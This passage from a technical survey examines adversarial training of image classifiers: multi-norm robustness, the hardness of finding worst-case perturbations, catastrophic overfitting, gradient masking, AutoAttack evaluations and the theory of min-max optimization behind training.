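Recent results have improved on these methods without removing the problem. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each input to specialized subnetworks. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the network classified 73.6% of unchanged images correctly. Under attacks from all three balls, its accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for the combined search of Maini and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies under attack were 18.2% and 15.2%.

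Most leading models are still trained against a single norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, worst-case robustness across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than ℓ∞ robustness. Models trained against ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

### When robustness carries over

Robustness to one kind of change often brings some robustness to others, so the perturbation set may not need to be exactly right, but this benefit is not guaranteed. On a version of CIFAR-10 with ordinary noise, blur and compression, Maini and colleagues measured 66.0% accuracy for a standard network, 75.0% after ℓ∞ training and 82.7% after ℓ2 training, but only 57.8% after ℓ1 training. They saw "no principled reason" to expect robustness outside the perturbation set used in training.

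In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether ℓ∞ training also protects networks against other deliberate attacks. They used six attacks that the networks had not met in training, including worst-case fog, snow, warping and JPEG compression errors. A score of 100 meant that a network was as robust to an attack as networks trained against it. The average score was 14.0 after ordinary training and 42.3 after ℓ∞ training with ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale. Raising ε to 32 increased the score against ℓ∞ attacks, the kind used in training, from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the six unforeseen attacks to 31.8.

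Robustness may also transfer in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already trained against ℓ∞ changes. Training against norm-bounded changes improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter properties of the whole picture such as its colors or orientation, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded changes.

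In one case, simple algebra shows why robustness carries over. Take a linear classifier with weights w that is correct on some input by a margin m, and suppose that no ℓ∞ change of size ε∞ and no ℓ1 change of size ε₁ can fool it. Then ε∞ times the sum of the absolute weights is less than m, and so is ε₁ times the largest absolute weight. The sum of the squared weights is at most the product of that sum and that largest weight, so it is less than m²/(ε₁ε∞). An ℓ2 change of size ε₂ lowers the margin by at most ε₂‖w‖₂, and it follows that the prediction is safe whenever

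ε₂ ≤ √(ε₁ε∞)

For Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 radii, the right-hand side is √(12 × 0.03) = 0.6, which exceeds their ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For their MNIST radii it is 1.73, slightly less than their ℓ2 radius of 2. When they left the ℓ2 ball out of training on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks fell by only 2%. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that Croce and Hein derived a certificate for all such norms from certificates for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Coverage depends on the radii, however. *S2O* (2026) includes a test with limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, where the formula covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.61.

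Dai and colleagues give a more general condition for a network that first computes a vector of features and then classifies it. Let S be the training set of perturbations and T the larger set that the attacker uses. For each input, find the greatest distance between the features of any two points in T, and call the average of these distances V(T). Then

robust loss over T − robust loss over S ≤ C · V(T)

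where C limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The reason is that S always includes the unchanged input, and the worst point in T cannot have a much higher loss than that input if their features are close. Robustness therefore carries over when the new changes barely move the features. But calculating V(T) requires knowing T, which is exactly what a defender facing an unforeseen attack does not know. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* accepts this limit and studies how to retrain a model when new kinds of attack appear after deployment.

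The objective does not directly constrain a classifier's behavior far from the training images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two proposed classes. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched 48.6% to 51.3% of the answers. Their average had to be 50%, because every answer matched exactly one classifier of each pair, but none scored far above the others, as a classifier that classified the pictures the way people do would have.

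Seventeen other robust models provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD were not significantly closer to the human answers. Reznik and colleagues do not count this as a failure of robustness in the technical sense, because the pictures were not restricted to the small neighborhoods of natural images covered in training.

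## The inner attack: why a weak search gives false assurance

PGD searches the perturbation set for the highest loss by following the gradient uphill. This would be enough if the loss were a concave function of the input, because every local maximum would then be the highest point. The loss of a deep network is not concave and can have many local maxima of different heights. PGD ends near whichever one its starting point leads to, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training lowers that bound, which does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls too.

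### How hard the exact search is

Most theorems about the exact problem concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked for every such network would also give a fast way to solve a large family of search problems. Nobody knows a fast way to solve them all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

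*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by building a network from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. The network has one input between 0 (false) and 1 (true) for each variable, and four ReLUs for each clause. Three of the ReLUs add 1/3 for each true part of the clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true part after the first, so the clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output if any part is true and nothing otherwise. Inputs between 0 and 1 do not help the attacker, because rounding them to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the output.

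With 300 clauses, the highest output is 100 if some assignment satisfies them all, and at most 99⅔ if none does. The allowed inputs form an ordinary ℓ∞ box with center 0.5 and ε = 0.5, so an exact inner attack on this network would solve 3SAT.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the highest output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each of them, so checking every region gives the maximum. With ℓ layers, n units in each hidden layer and d inputs, this takes time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), which is 10^30 for a two-layer network with 1,000 units and only ten inputs. They also show that no general method is substantially faster under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard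 assumption about how hard 3SAT is.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that this search is also hard, even approximately. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the smallest ℓ1 change for a network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

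These networks might be hard only because of their carefully chosen weights. Soltanalian rules this out by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight. The proof uses lists of clauses where either some assignment satisfies every clause or all assignments violate at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard, and the noise has a probability above 99.96% of leaving the answer unchanged.

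All of these theorems concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian points out that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard. Unless P = NP, neither PGD nor any other fast attack can be guaranteed to find the maximum on every network. Whether PGD gets close on the networks people actually train is an empirical question.

### The evidence that PGD comes close

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the box around each of several test images, until the loss stopped rising. The end points were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and therefore that a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing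 time.

But tightly clustered results do not show that a search came close to the maximum. An artificial loss for an image with 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, shows why. Each pixel can move by an amount t between −1 and 1, which adds 2t to the loss if t is positive and −t if t is negative. PGD moves a pixel that starts above zero to 1, where it adds 2, and a pixel that starts below zero to −1, where it adds only 1. From random starting points, PGD reaches a total loss of 1,176 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. All but a handful of 100,000 runs would end with a loss between 1,120 and 1,232, even though their final points would be far apart. The maximum is 1,568, with every pixel at 1.

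Trained networks may look nothing like this example, but PGD seems to fall short on them too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues with 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, at seven different step sizes. The loss tended to level off below what a version with an adaptive step size reached. A plateau in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the search has finished.

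The original MNIST results also depend on how long the attack runs. All four rows of this table describe the same network and the same perturbation set:

| PGD steps per run | Random starts | Total steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Repeating the 40-step attack from 20 starting points lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, even though the losses from different starts were similar. If an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss determines whether a run crosses it.

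The best support for the conjecture comes from later attempts to break these networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited anyone to attack a network that they had trained in the same way. Its accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 92.52% under a single run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% with 50 restarts. By August 2021, after almost four years of attacks by other researchers, the lowest accuracy was 88.00%, which is only 162 fewer correct images than under PGD with restarts. For the released CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

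So PGD with many restarts came fairly close to the best known attack on this MNIST network, while a single run overestimated the network's accuracy by at least 4.5 points. Training also uses a single run, which is shorter than the one tested here.

### Training against an attack that is too weak

If the inner attack is much weaker than this, training can fail completely, as it did when Mądry and colleagues trained a network against single-step FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that small changes to the single step decide between partial success and total failure. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten starting points:

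| Attack used in training | Unchanged images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The incentive to use one step is strong because the FGSM networks took about 12 minutes to train, while the PGD network took 69. Wong and colleagues call the two failures examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses its robustness within a single pass through the training data.

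Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse during training. For the first 22 or so passes, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Around pass 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so tracking it alone would have made the model look about twice as robust.

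This happens because FGSM treats the loss as linear inside the box. If the loss is nearly linear there, the corner that FGSM picks is close to the true worst point, and lowering the loss at that corner makes the network more robust. But training can also lower the loss at the corner by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the image no longer leads to high losses. The training objective doesn't penalize this because it measures the loss only at the corner FGSM picks.

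Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends by comparing the gradient's direction at an image with its direction at a random point in the same box. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the directions are unrelated. The cosine dropped sharply when the collapse happened. Depth is not the cause, because they produced the same failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the loss strongly nonlinear.

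Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it exposes the network to a greater variety of perturbations. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted PGD's output to corners of the box during training, which removed most of the variety. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With a step of 10/255, the random start gives perturbations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that plain step gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start.

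Shorter steps only postpone the collapse. With a random start, training worked at ε = 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, a random start delayed it from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty that keeps the gradients in the box pointing in similar directions. This prevented the collapse at larger ε too and brought single-step training closer to ten-step PGD.

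### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. The attack then fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. The thresholds in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues made ℓ2 attacks fail in this way.

The scale of a network's outputs can be enough to cause masking. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the highest score highest, so it changes no prediction and cannot make the classifier more or less robust. But it does change the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, this gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's score leads by 2, then 1 − p is 0.12. After the multiplication it leads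 by 200, and 1 − p is about 10^-87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so when the gradient is zero it does not move the input.

Croce and Hein found this effect in a CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients and gave a far more accurate estimate of the same network's robustness.

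A defense with masked gradients can look excellent until someone tries a different attack. Wong et al. describe a long series of defenses that stronger attacks later defeated, and credit Uesato et al. and Athalye et al. with starting to break published defenses in large numbers in 2018. Adversarial training with PGD survived, which is a good reason to prefer it to untested ideas, but the failure of past attacks doesn't prove that stronger ones will fail.

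### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

- The first is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
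- The second runs the same search on a different objective, for nine wrong classes in turn. The objective is based on the gap between the wrong and correct scores, divided by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so it avoids the scaling problem.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

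The differences between the four matter more than the strength of any one of them. The table shows accuracy on five networks, including defenses by Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020):

| Network | Originally reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
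| Mądry, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The Pang network appears to have 89.5% robust accuracy under the popular cross-entropy attack, but its true robust accuracy is 0%. FAB left the Xiao network's accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unchanged images, while random search reduced it to about 20%. When random search beats every gradient attack by a wide margin, masked gradients are a likely explanation.

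Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published papers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. The most robust defenses were all variants of adversarial training.

However, a new defense may defeat all four of these fixed attacks, either by accident or because its designers adjusted it until it did. Researchers therefore also use adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defense. They work out which part of the model makes existing attacks fail, choose an objective that is high exactly when the defense gives a wrong answer, and pick a search method suited to that objective.

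When a classifier makes random choices at test time, a single gradient is mostly noise, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point before every step. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of the nine results they checked, in one case from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%. They recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defenses. The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks.

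### What a stronger attack can settle

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input, since anyone can check that the changed image is in the perturbation set and that the model misclassifies it. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it.

More computing time helps to separate the two, but nobody knows in advance how much is enough. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of AutoAttack's components past their default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from ImageNet-100. The attacks often found their best result only after AutoAttack would have stopped, and the number of steps needed varied from image to image. Even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were not always enough.

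Liang and colleagues propose a solver that reports how close its final point is to a stationary point, where small moves no longer raise the loss. This measure can show that a search stopped too early, but not whether it reached the highest maximum or a lower one, since both are stationary. In the artificial example above, every run of PGD would pass such a check.

A 2026 method comes with a proof that the attack succeeds. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, attack a target model whose weights they cannot see:

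1. They train a small substitute model to copy the target's answers near the chosen image.
2. They find an adversarial example for the substitute and try it on the target.
3. If it fails, they add the target's answer to the training data, shrink the region of the search, and start again with a new substitute.

They prove that this method yields an adversarial example for the target within a fixed number of rounds, under assumptions that include the substitute reproducing the target's labels on all the collected points with some confidence. The aim is to show that a model is not robust, for example when a regulator asks.

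If the target has no adversarial example in the box, no algorithm can find one, so the assumptions cannot all hold for a model that is robust at that image. When the method fails, we cannot tell from the failure whether the model is robust or an assumption is false. Chistyakova and Pautov stress that nobody can guarantee that a defense tested only by experiment will withstand new attacks.

Certificates can limit how much further a future attack could lower a network's accuracy. Croce and Hein's tests include one MNIST network with certificates, by Zhang and colleagues (2020). AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32% against any attack with the same perturbation set. Such an attack could therefore cause errors on at most 64 more of the 10,000 test images.

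## The outer training step: whether training lowers the worst-case loss

To solve the minimax problem, training must find the worst input and also change the weights to lower the highest loss in the perturbation set. Adversarial training holds the attacked input fixed while it updates the weights, even though a different input may have the highest loss after the update. A short enough step lowers the loss at the attacked input, but the loss may rise elsewhere in the set.

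### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined as a maximum. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any allowed change δ to one input can cause when the weights are θ. The theorem has three conditions:

- The set S of allowed changes is compact. A norm ball that includes its boundary satisfies this.
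- For each δ in S, the loss is differentiable with respect to the weights.
- This gradient varies continuously with θ and δ.

Under these conditions, φ has a slope in every direction h, even at weights where it has no gradient:

slope of φ along h = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

S*(θ) is the set of changes that maximize the loss at θ. If there is exactly one, φ has a gradient at θ, and it equals the gradient of the loss at that worst input. Training on that input then follows the gradient of the worst-case loss.

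Mądry and colleagues added a corollary that also covers ties. They concluded that if a change reaches the highest loss and the gradient there is not zero, a small step against that gradient lowers φ. Their proof sets h equal to the gradient and shows that φ rises along h. If φ were differentiable, it would then fall in the opposite direction. But φ is a maximum, so it can have a kink where several changes tie, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

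Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, refuted the corollary with a counterexample. A loss with two weights is enough to show the problem:

f(θ, δ) = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, with δ between −1 and 1

The worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ = (0, 0), every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximizer. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1, where the gradient is (1, 2). A gradient descent step of size t moves θ to (−t, −2t). The loss at δ = 1 falls to −5t, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to −t + 4t = 3t, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 3t. This happens for every positive t, so a smaller learning rate does not help. A step along −(1, 0) to (−t, 0) would have lowered the worst-case loss to −t.

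Exact ties are rare, because the weights at which φ has a kink take up no volume in weight space. But near-ties cause the same trouble when steps have a realistic size. At θ = (0, 0.01), δ = 1 is the only maximizer and the worst-case loss is 0.02. A step of size t against the gradient (1, 2) lowers the worst-case loss if t is below about 0.013, but t = 0.1 raises it to 0.28. Minimizing a maximum also tends to create ties, since training lowers the largest loss until another is just as large. In the example, the worst-case loss for any given θ₁ is lowest at θ₂ = 0, where all values of δ tie.

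In trained networks, many different perturbations seem to nearly tie for the highest loss. Attacks from different starting points end far apart but reach similar losses, as slides on the work of Robey and colleagues also show.

Training can still recover from a single bad step. If the attack in the example keeps finding a true maximizer, and again returns δ = 1 at the tie, the next steps lead to (−2t, 0), (−3t, −2t) and (−4t, 0). The worst-case loss goes from 3t to −2t, t and −4t, so it falls overall but not at every step. This behavior is more general when the loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ. Descent along subgradients with suitably shrinking steps approaches the minimum of a convex function, even though single steps may increase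 it. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so this result does not apply to it.

### When the attack misses the worst input

Danskin's theorem also requires a true maximizer, and PGD may stop at a local maximum with a lower loss. Liang and colleagues describe a more general version for losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, but it still requires a globally worst input. The gradient at any other input may be useless for lowering the worst-case loss. Suppose the attacker has two options, A with a loss of 1 whatever the weight θ is, and B with a loss of 2 + θ. Lowering θ from 0 would lower the worst-case loss, but if the attack returns A, the gradient is zero and training leaves θ unchanged.

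Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks violate the theorem's conditions. They argued that training will practically never land on a kink of a ReLU. For attacks that stop at a local maximum, they proposed considering only a smaller region around that maximum, in which no point has a higher loss. At best, the argument then shows that training lowers the worst-case loss over that region, but the loss could still rise elsewhere in the perturbation set. Maini and colleagues conceded that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to an approximate attack and relied on the good results in practice.

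In the original experiments, the attack loss fell steadily during training, which Mądry and colleagues took as a sign that they were solving the minimax problem. But the attack loss also fell in the FGSM collapse described earlier, even as robustness disappeared, so a falling attack loss does not supply the missing proof that training lowers the worst-case loss.

### A corrected descent direction

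Latorre and colleagues derived a new rule from the correct reading of the theorem and called it Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it combines the gradients at a finite set of adversarial examples. For one input, it works like this:

1. Run several attacks and keep the adversarial examples they find.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at each of them.
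3. Among all weighted averages of these gradients, find the shortest vector v, and step against it.

Every gradient in the collection has a dot product with v of at least ‖v‖², because otherwise mixing in more of that gradient would give a shorter average. A small step against v therefore lowers the loss at every collected point. In the example with two weights, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their shortest average is (1, 0), and the step that worked was a step against it. If v is zero, no direction lowers the loss to first order at every collected point.

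The rule only accounts for the examples in the collection, so if the attacks miss a maximizer, the loss at that point may still rise. Each additional example requires another attack and another gradient.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on networks with smooth activations instead of ReLUs and without batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch. DDi raised the robustness of these networks faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and they acknowledged that current theory cannot explain why. The refuted corollary therefore leaves a gap in the justification of adversarial training, but repairing it has not produced a better method for common networks.

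*Extreme Miscalibration* later applied DDi to classifiers of movie reviews, also with discouraging results. Accuracy averaged over four attacks was 55.9% with DDi and 48.3% with training on unchanged text. Much of this accuracy came from gradient masking, described in the previous section, caused by overconfident scores. When the attacks first rescaled the scores, the averages dropped to 24.0% and 23.4%, respectively.

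### Training that goes in circles

Adversarial training may not converge even when the attack is perfect. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) treats it as a game in which attacker and classifier take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. The classifier is linear, so the attacker's best response has an exact formula. The paper proves that the game may still never converge if the data contain non-robust features, which help classify ordinary inputs but which the attacker can reverse.

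Suppose a feature averages 0.02 times the label, which is +1 or −1, and the attacker can shift it by 0.04. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts its average to −0.02 times the label. The best weight on the shifted data is negative. If training switches to that weight, the attacker shifts the average to 0.06 times the label instead, and the best weight is positive again. A weight of zero gives the lowest worst-case loss, but alternating between the attacker's best response and the classifier's never reaches it.

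Real training takes a small gradient step instead of the full best response used in this game, which makes the swings smaller. Standard adversarial training still did not converge in the paper's experiments. The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The classifier is the same in every equilibrium, and it is robust.

The paper also describes how to avoid the cycle by substituting the formula for the worst input into the loss and minimizing the result. For a linear classifier, this is the loss with the term ε‖w‖₁ from the first section. Raising the weight of the feature above by 0.1 adds 0.002 to the average margin but takes away 0.004 in the worst case, so minimizing the loss drives the weight to zero. Deep networks have no such formula.

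### What the hardness results rule out

A more modest goal than solving the minimax problem is to find a stationary point. This is a pair of weights and attack at which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by an allowed move, judging only by the gradients:

−∇θf · (θ′ − θ) ≤ ε and ∇δf · (δ′ − δ) ≤ ε for all allowed θ′ and δ′

Such a point always exists for a smooth function f on bounded, convex sets of moves. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding one is hard when one player's move can restrict the other's. Their proof does not cover adversarial training, where the attacker's box is the same for all weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extended the result to independent moves by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when every variable ranges from 0 to 1.

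PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In its model problem, we get one end of a path in an enormous network of one-way paths, plus a rule for finding the nodes before and after any given node, and must find another end. Another end always exists, but following the path to it could take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also in PPAD, and nobody knows an efficient method for either problem.

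Proofs of such results usually make one player imitate the other. This fails in a minimax problem, because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encoded two hard problems in one function. Any stationary point of that function either satisfies all the gates of a logical circuit, which solves the first problem, or violates a gate in a way that reveals a solution to the second.

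The theorem implies that, unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find stationary points for all such functions in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε. Ordinary minimization is much easier because each gradient step, if short enough, lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. Gradient descent-ascent, which takes descent steps in θ and ascent steps in δ, has no comparable measure. For f = θδ with steps of 0.1, each round multiplies the squared distance from the stationary point (0, 0) by 1.01, so θ and δ spiral outward until they reach their bounds.

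*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a result that does not depend on PPAD ≠ P. If an algorithm learns about f only by asking for its value and gradient at chosen points, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of variables d. This holds even if ε shrinks only polynomially in d and the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries. In ordinary minimization, by contrast, on the order of 1/ε² queries are enough to find a stationary point.

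Min-max optimization can be hard even for simple functions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for polynomials of degree two in which each variable appears in at most three terms. With only one variable per player, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case. Asking for a hundred times more accuracy raises this bound about tenfold, which is mild compared with the exponential bound for many variables.

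All of these theorems are about the worst function in a class. They show that smoothness alone cannot give a general convergence guarantee for adversarial training, but they do not show that the losses of real networks are hard to optimize. They are also about finding stationary points, while a defender wants a low robust loss, whether or not the weights are stationary.

A stationary point would not bound the robust loss either. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model with one weight x predicts a label u that the attacker can set anywhere between −5 and 5. The loss is ½(x − u)² plus a term that depends only on x and is zero at x = 0. At x = 0 and u = 0, the gradients in x and u are both zero, and so is the loss. But the attacker can raise the loss to 12.5 by choosing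 u = 5 or u = −5. The stationary point is therefore the attacker's worst choice, and the gradient test does not distinguish it from the best one.

### Theorems that do guarantee success

Proofs that training lowers the worst-case loss need assumptions that exclude the hard cases. The best-known assumption is that the inner problem is concave. Sinha and colleagues make it strongly concave, which also makes the maximizer unique, by adding a penalty that grows with how far the attacker moves the input.

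Dong and colleagues do without concavity. They add a penalty to the loss that measures how much the attacker could gain by moving to a nearby point, and then run gradient descent on the variables of both players. Under three assumptions, this finds an ε-stationary point with roughly 1/ε² gradient evaluations:

- The loss has a gradient that changes at a limited rate, which excludes ReLU networks.
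- All points where the penalized loss is low lie in one bounded region.
- Near the attacker's stationary points, the attacker's gradient changes at least in proportion to the distance moved.

The example with the hidden loss of 12.5 satisfies their regularity condition, so even this guarantee leaves the robust loss open.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) bounds the robust error itself for two-layer networks. Training changes only the first layer, whose units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The main assumption is that some linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin γ larger than the attacker's Euclidean limit ν.

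The inner attack also changes. It maximizes −log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the score times the correct label, instead of the usual log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both increase as z falls, so the same input maximizes both. But when the network is confidently right, the usual loss has almost no gradient with respect to z, while the new one still has a substantial gradient.

The proof treats the two halves of the minimax problem separately. For any attack that stays within the limits, even a weak one, training makes the loss at the attacked points small. A second theorem shows that PGD on the modified loss finds a nearly optimal attack whenever a sufficiently effective one exists. Together, the two results bound the share of new inputs on which an attack can push the score past the decision boundary by at least β. The proof allows any positive β if the initialization is small enough, but it allows β = 0 only for linear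 networks.

The number of training steps grows as 1/(γ − ν)², so raising the attack limit from 50% to 90% of the margin requires 25 times as many steps. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data do not require a neural network, since a linear classifier would work. Their theorem is the first proof that adversarial training can succeed in this simple case.

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, do not assume separable data. They allow noisy labels and very general perturbation sets, and prove that adversarial training of a shallow ReLU network can bring the robust loss on new data arbitrarily close to the lowest any classifier could reach. The proof requires stopping training early, while the weights are still so close to their random starting values that the network is almost linear in them.

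Li and Telgarsky also let the defender choose the threshold, the score at which the predicted label changes, so that a low loss leads to a low error. If the robust logistic loss is within 0.01 of the optimum, the best threshold gives a robust error within about 12 percentage points of the lowest possible. In Frank and Niles-Weed's example, the robust error was 100% although the loss was nearly optimal. Raising the threshold slightly gives every input the same label and reduces the robust error to 50%, which is optimal there.

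The theorem's most demanding assumption is an oracle that returns the worst allowed input for every training example at every step. For ReLU networks in general, finding that input is the NP-hard problem described in the previous section. The theorem therefore shows what the outer step can achieve given a solution to the inner one, and it does not cover training with PGD.

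## From training examples to new inputs

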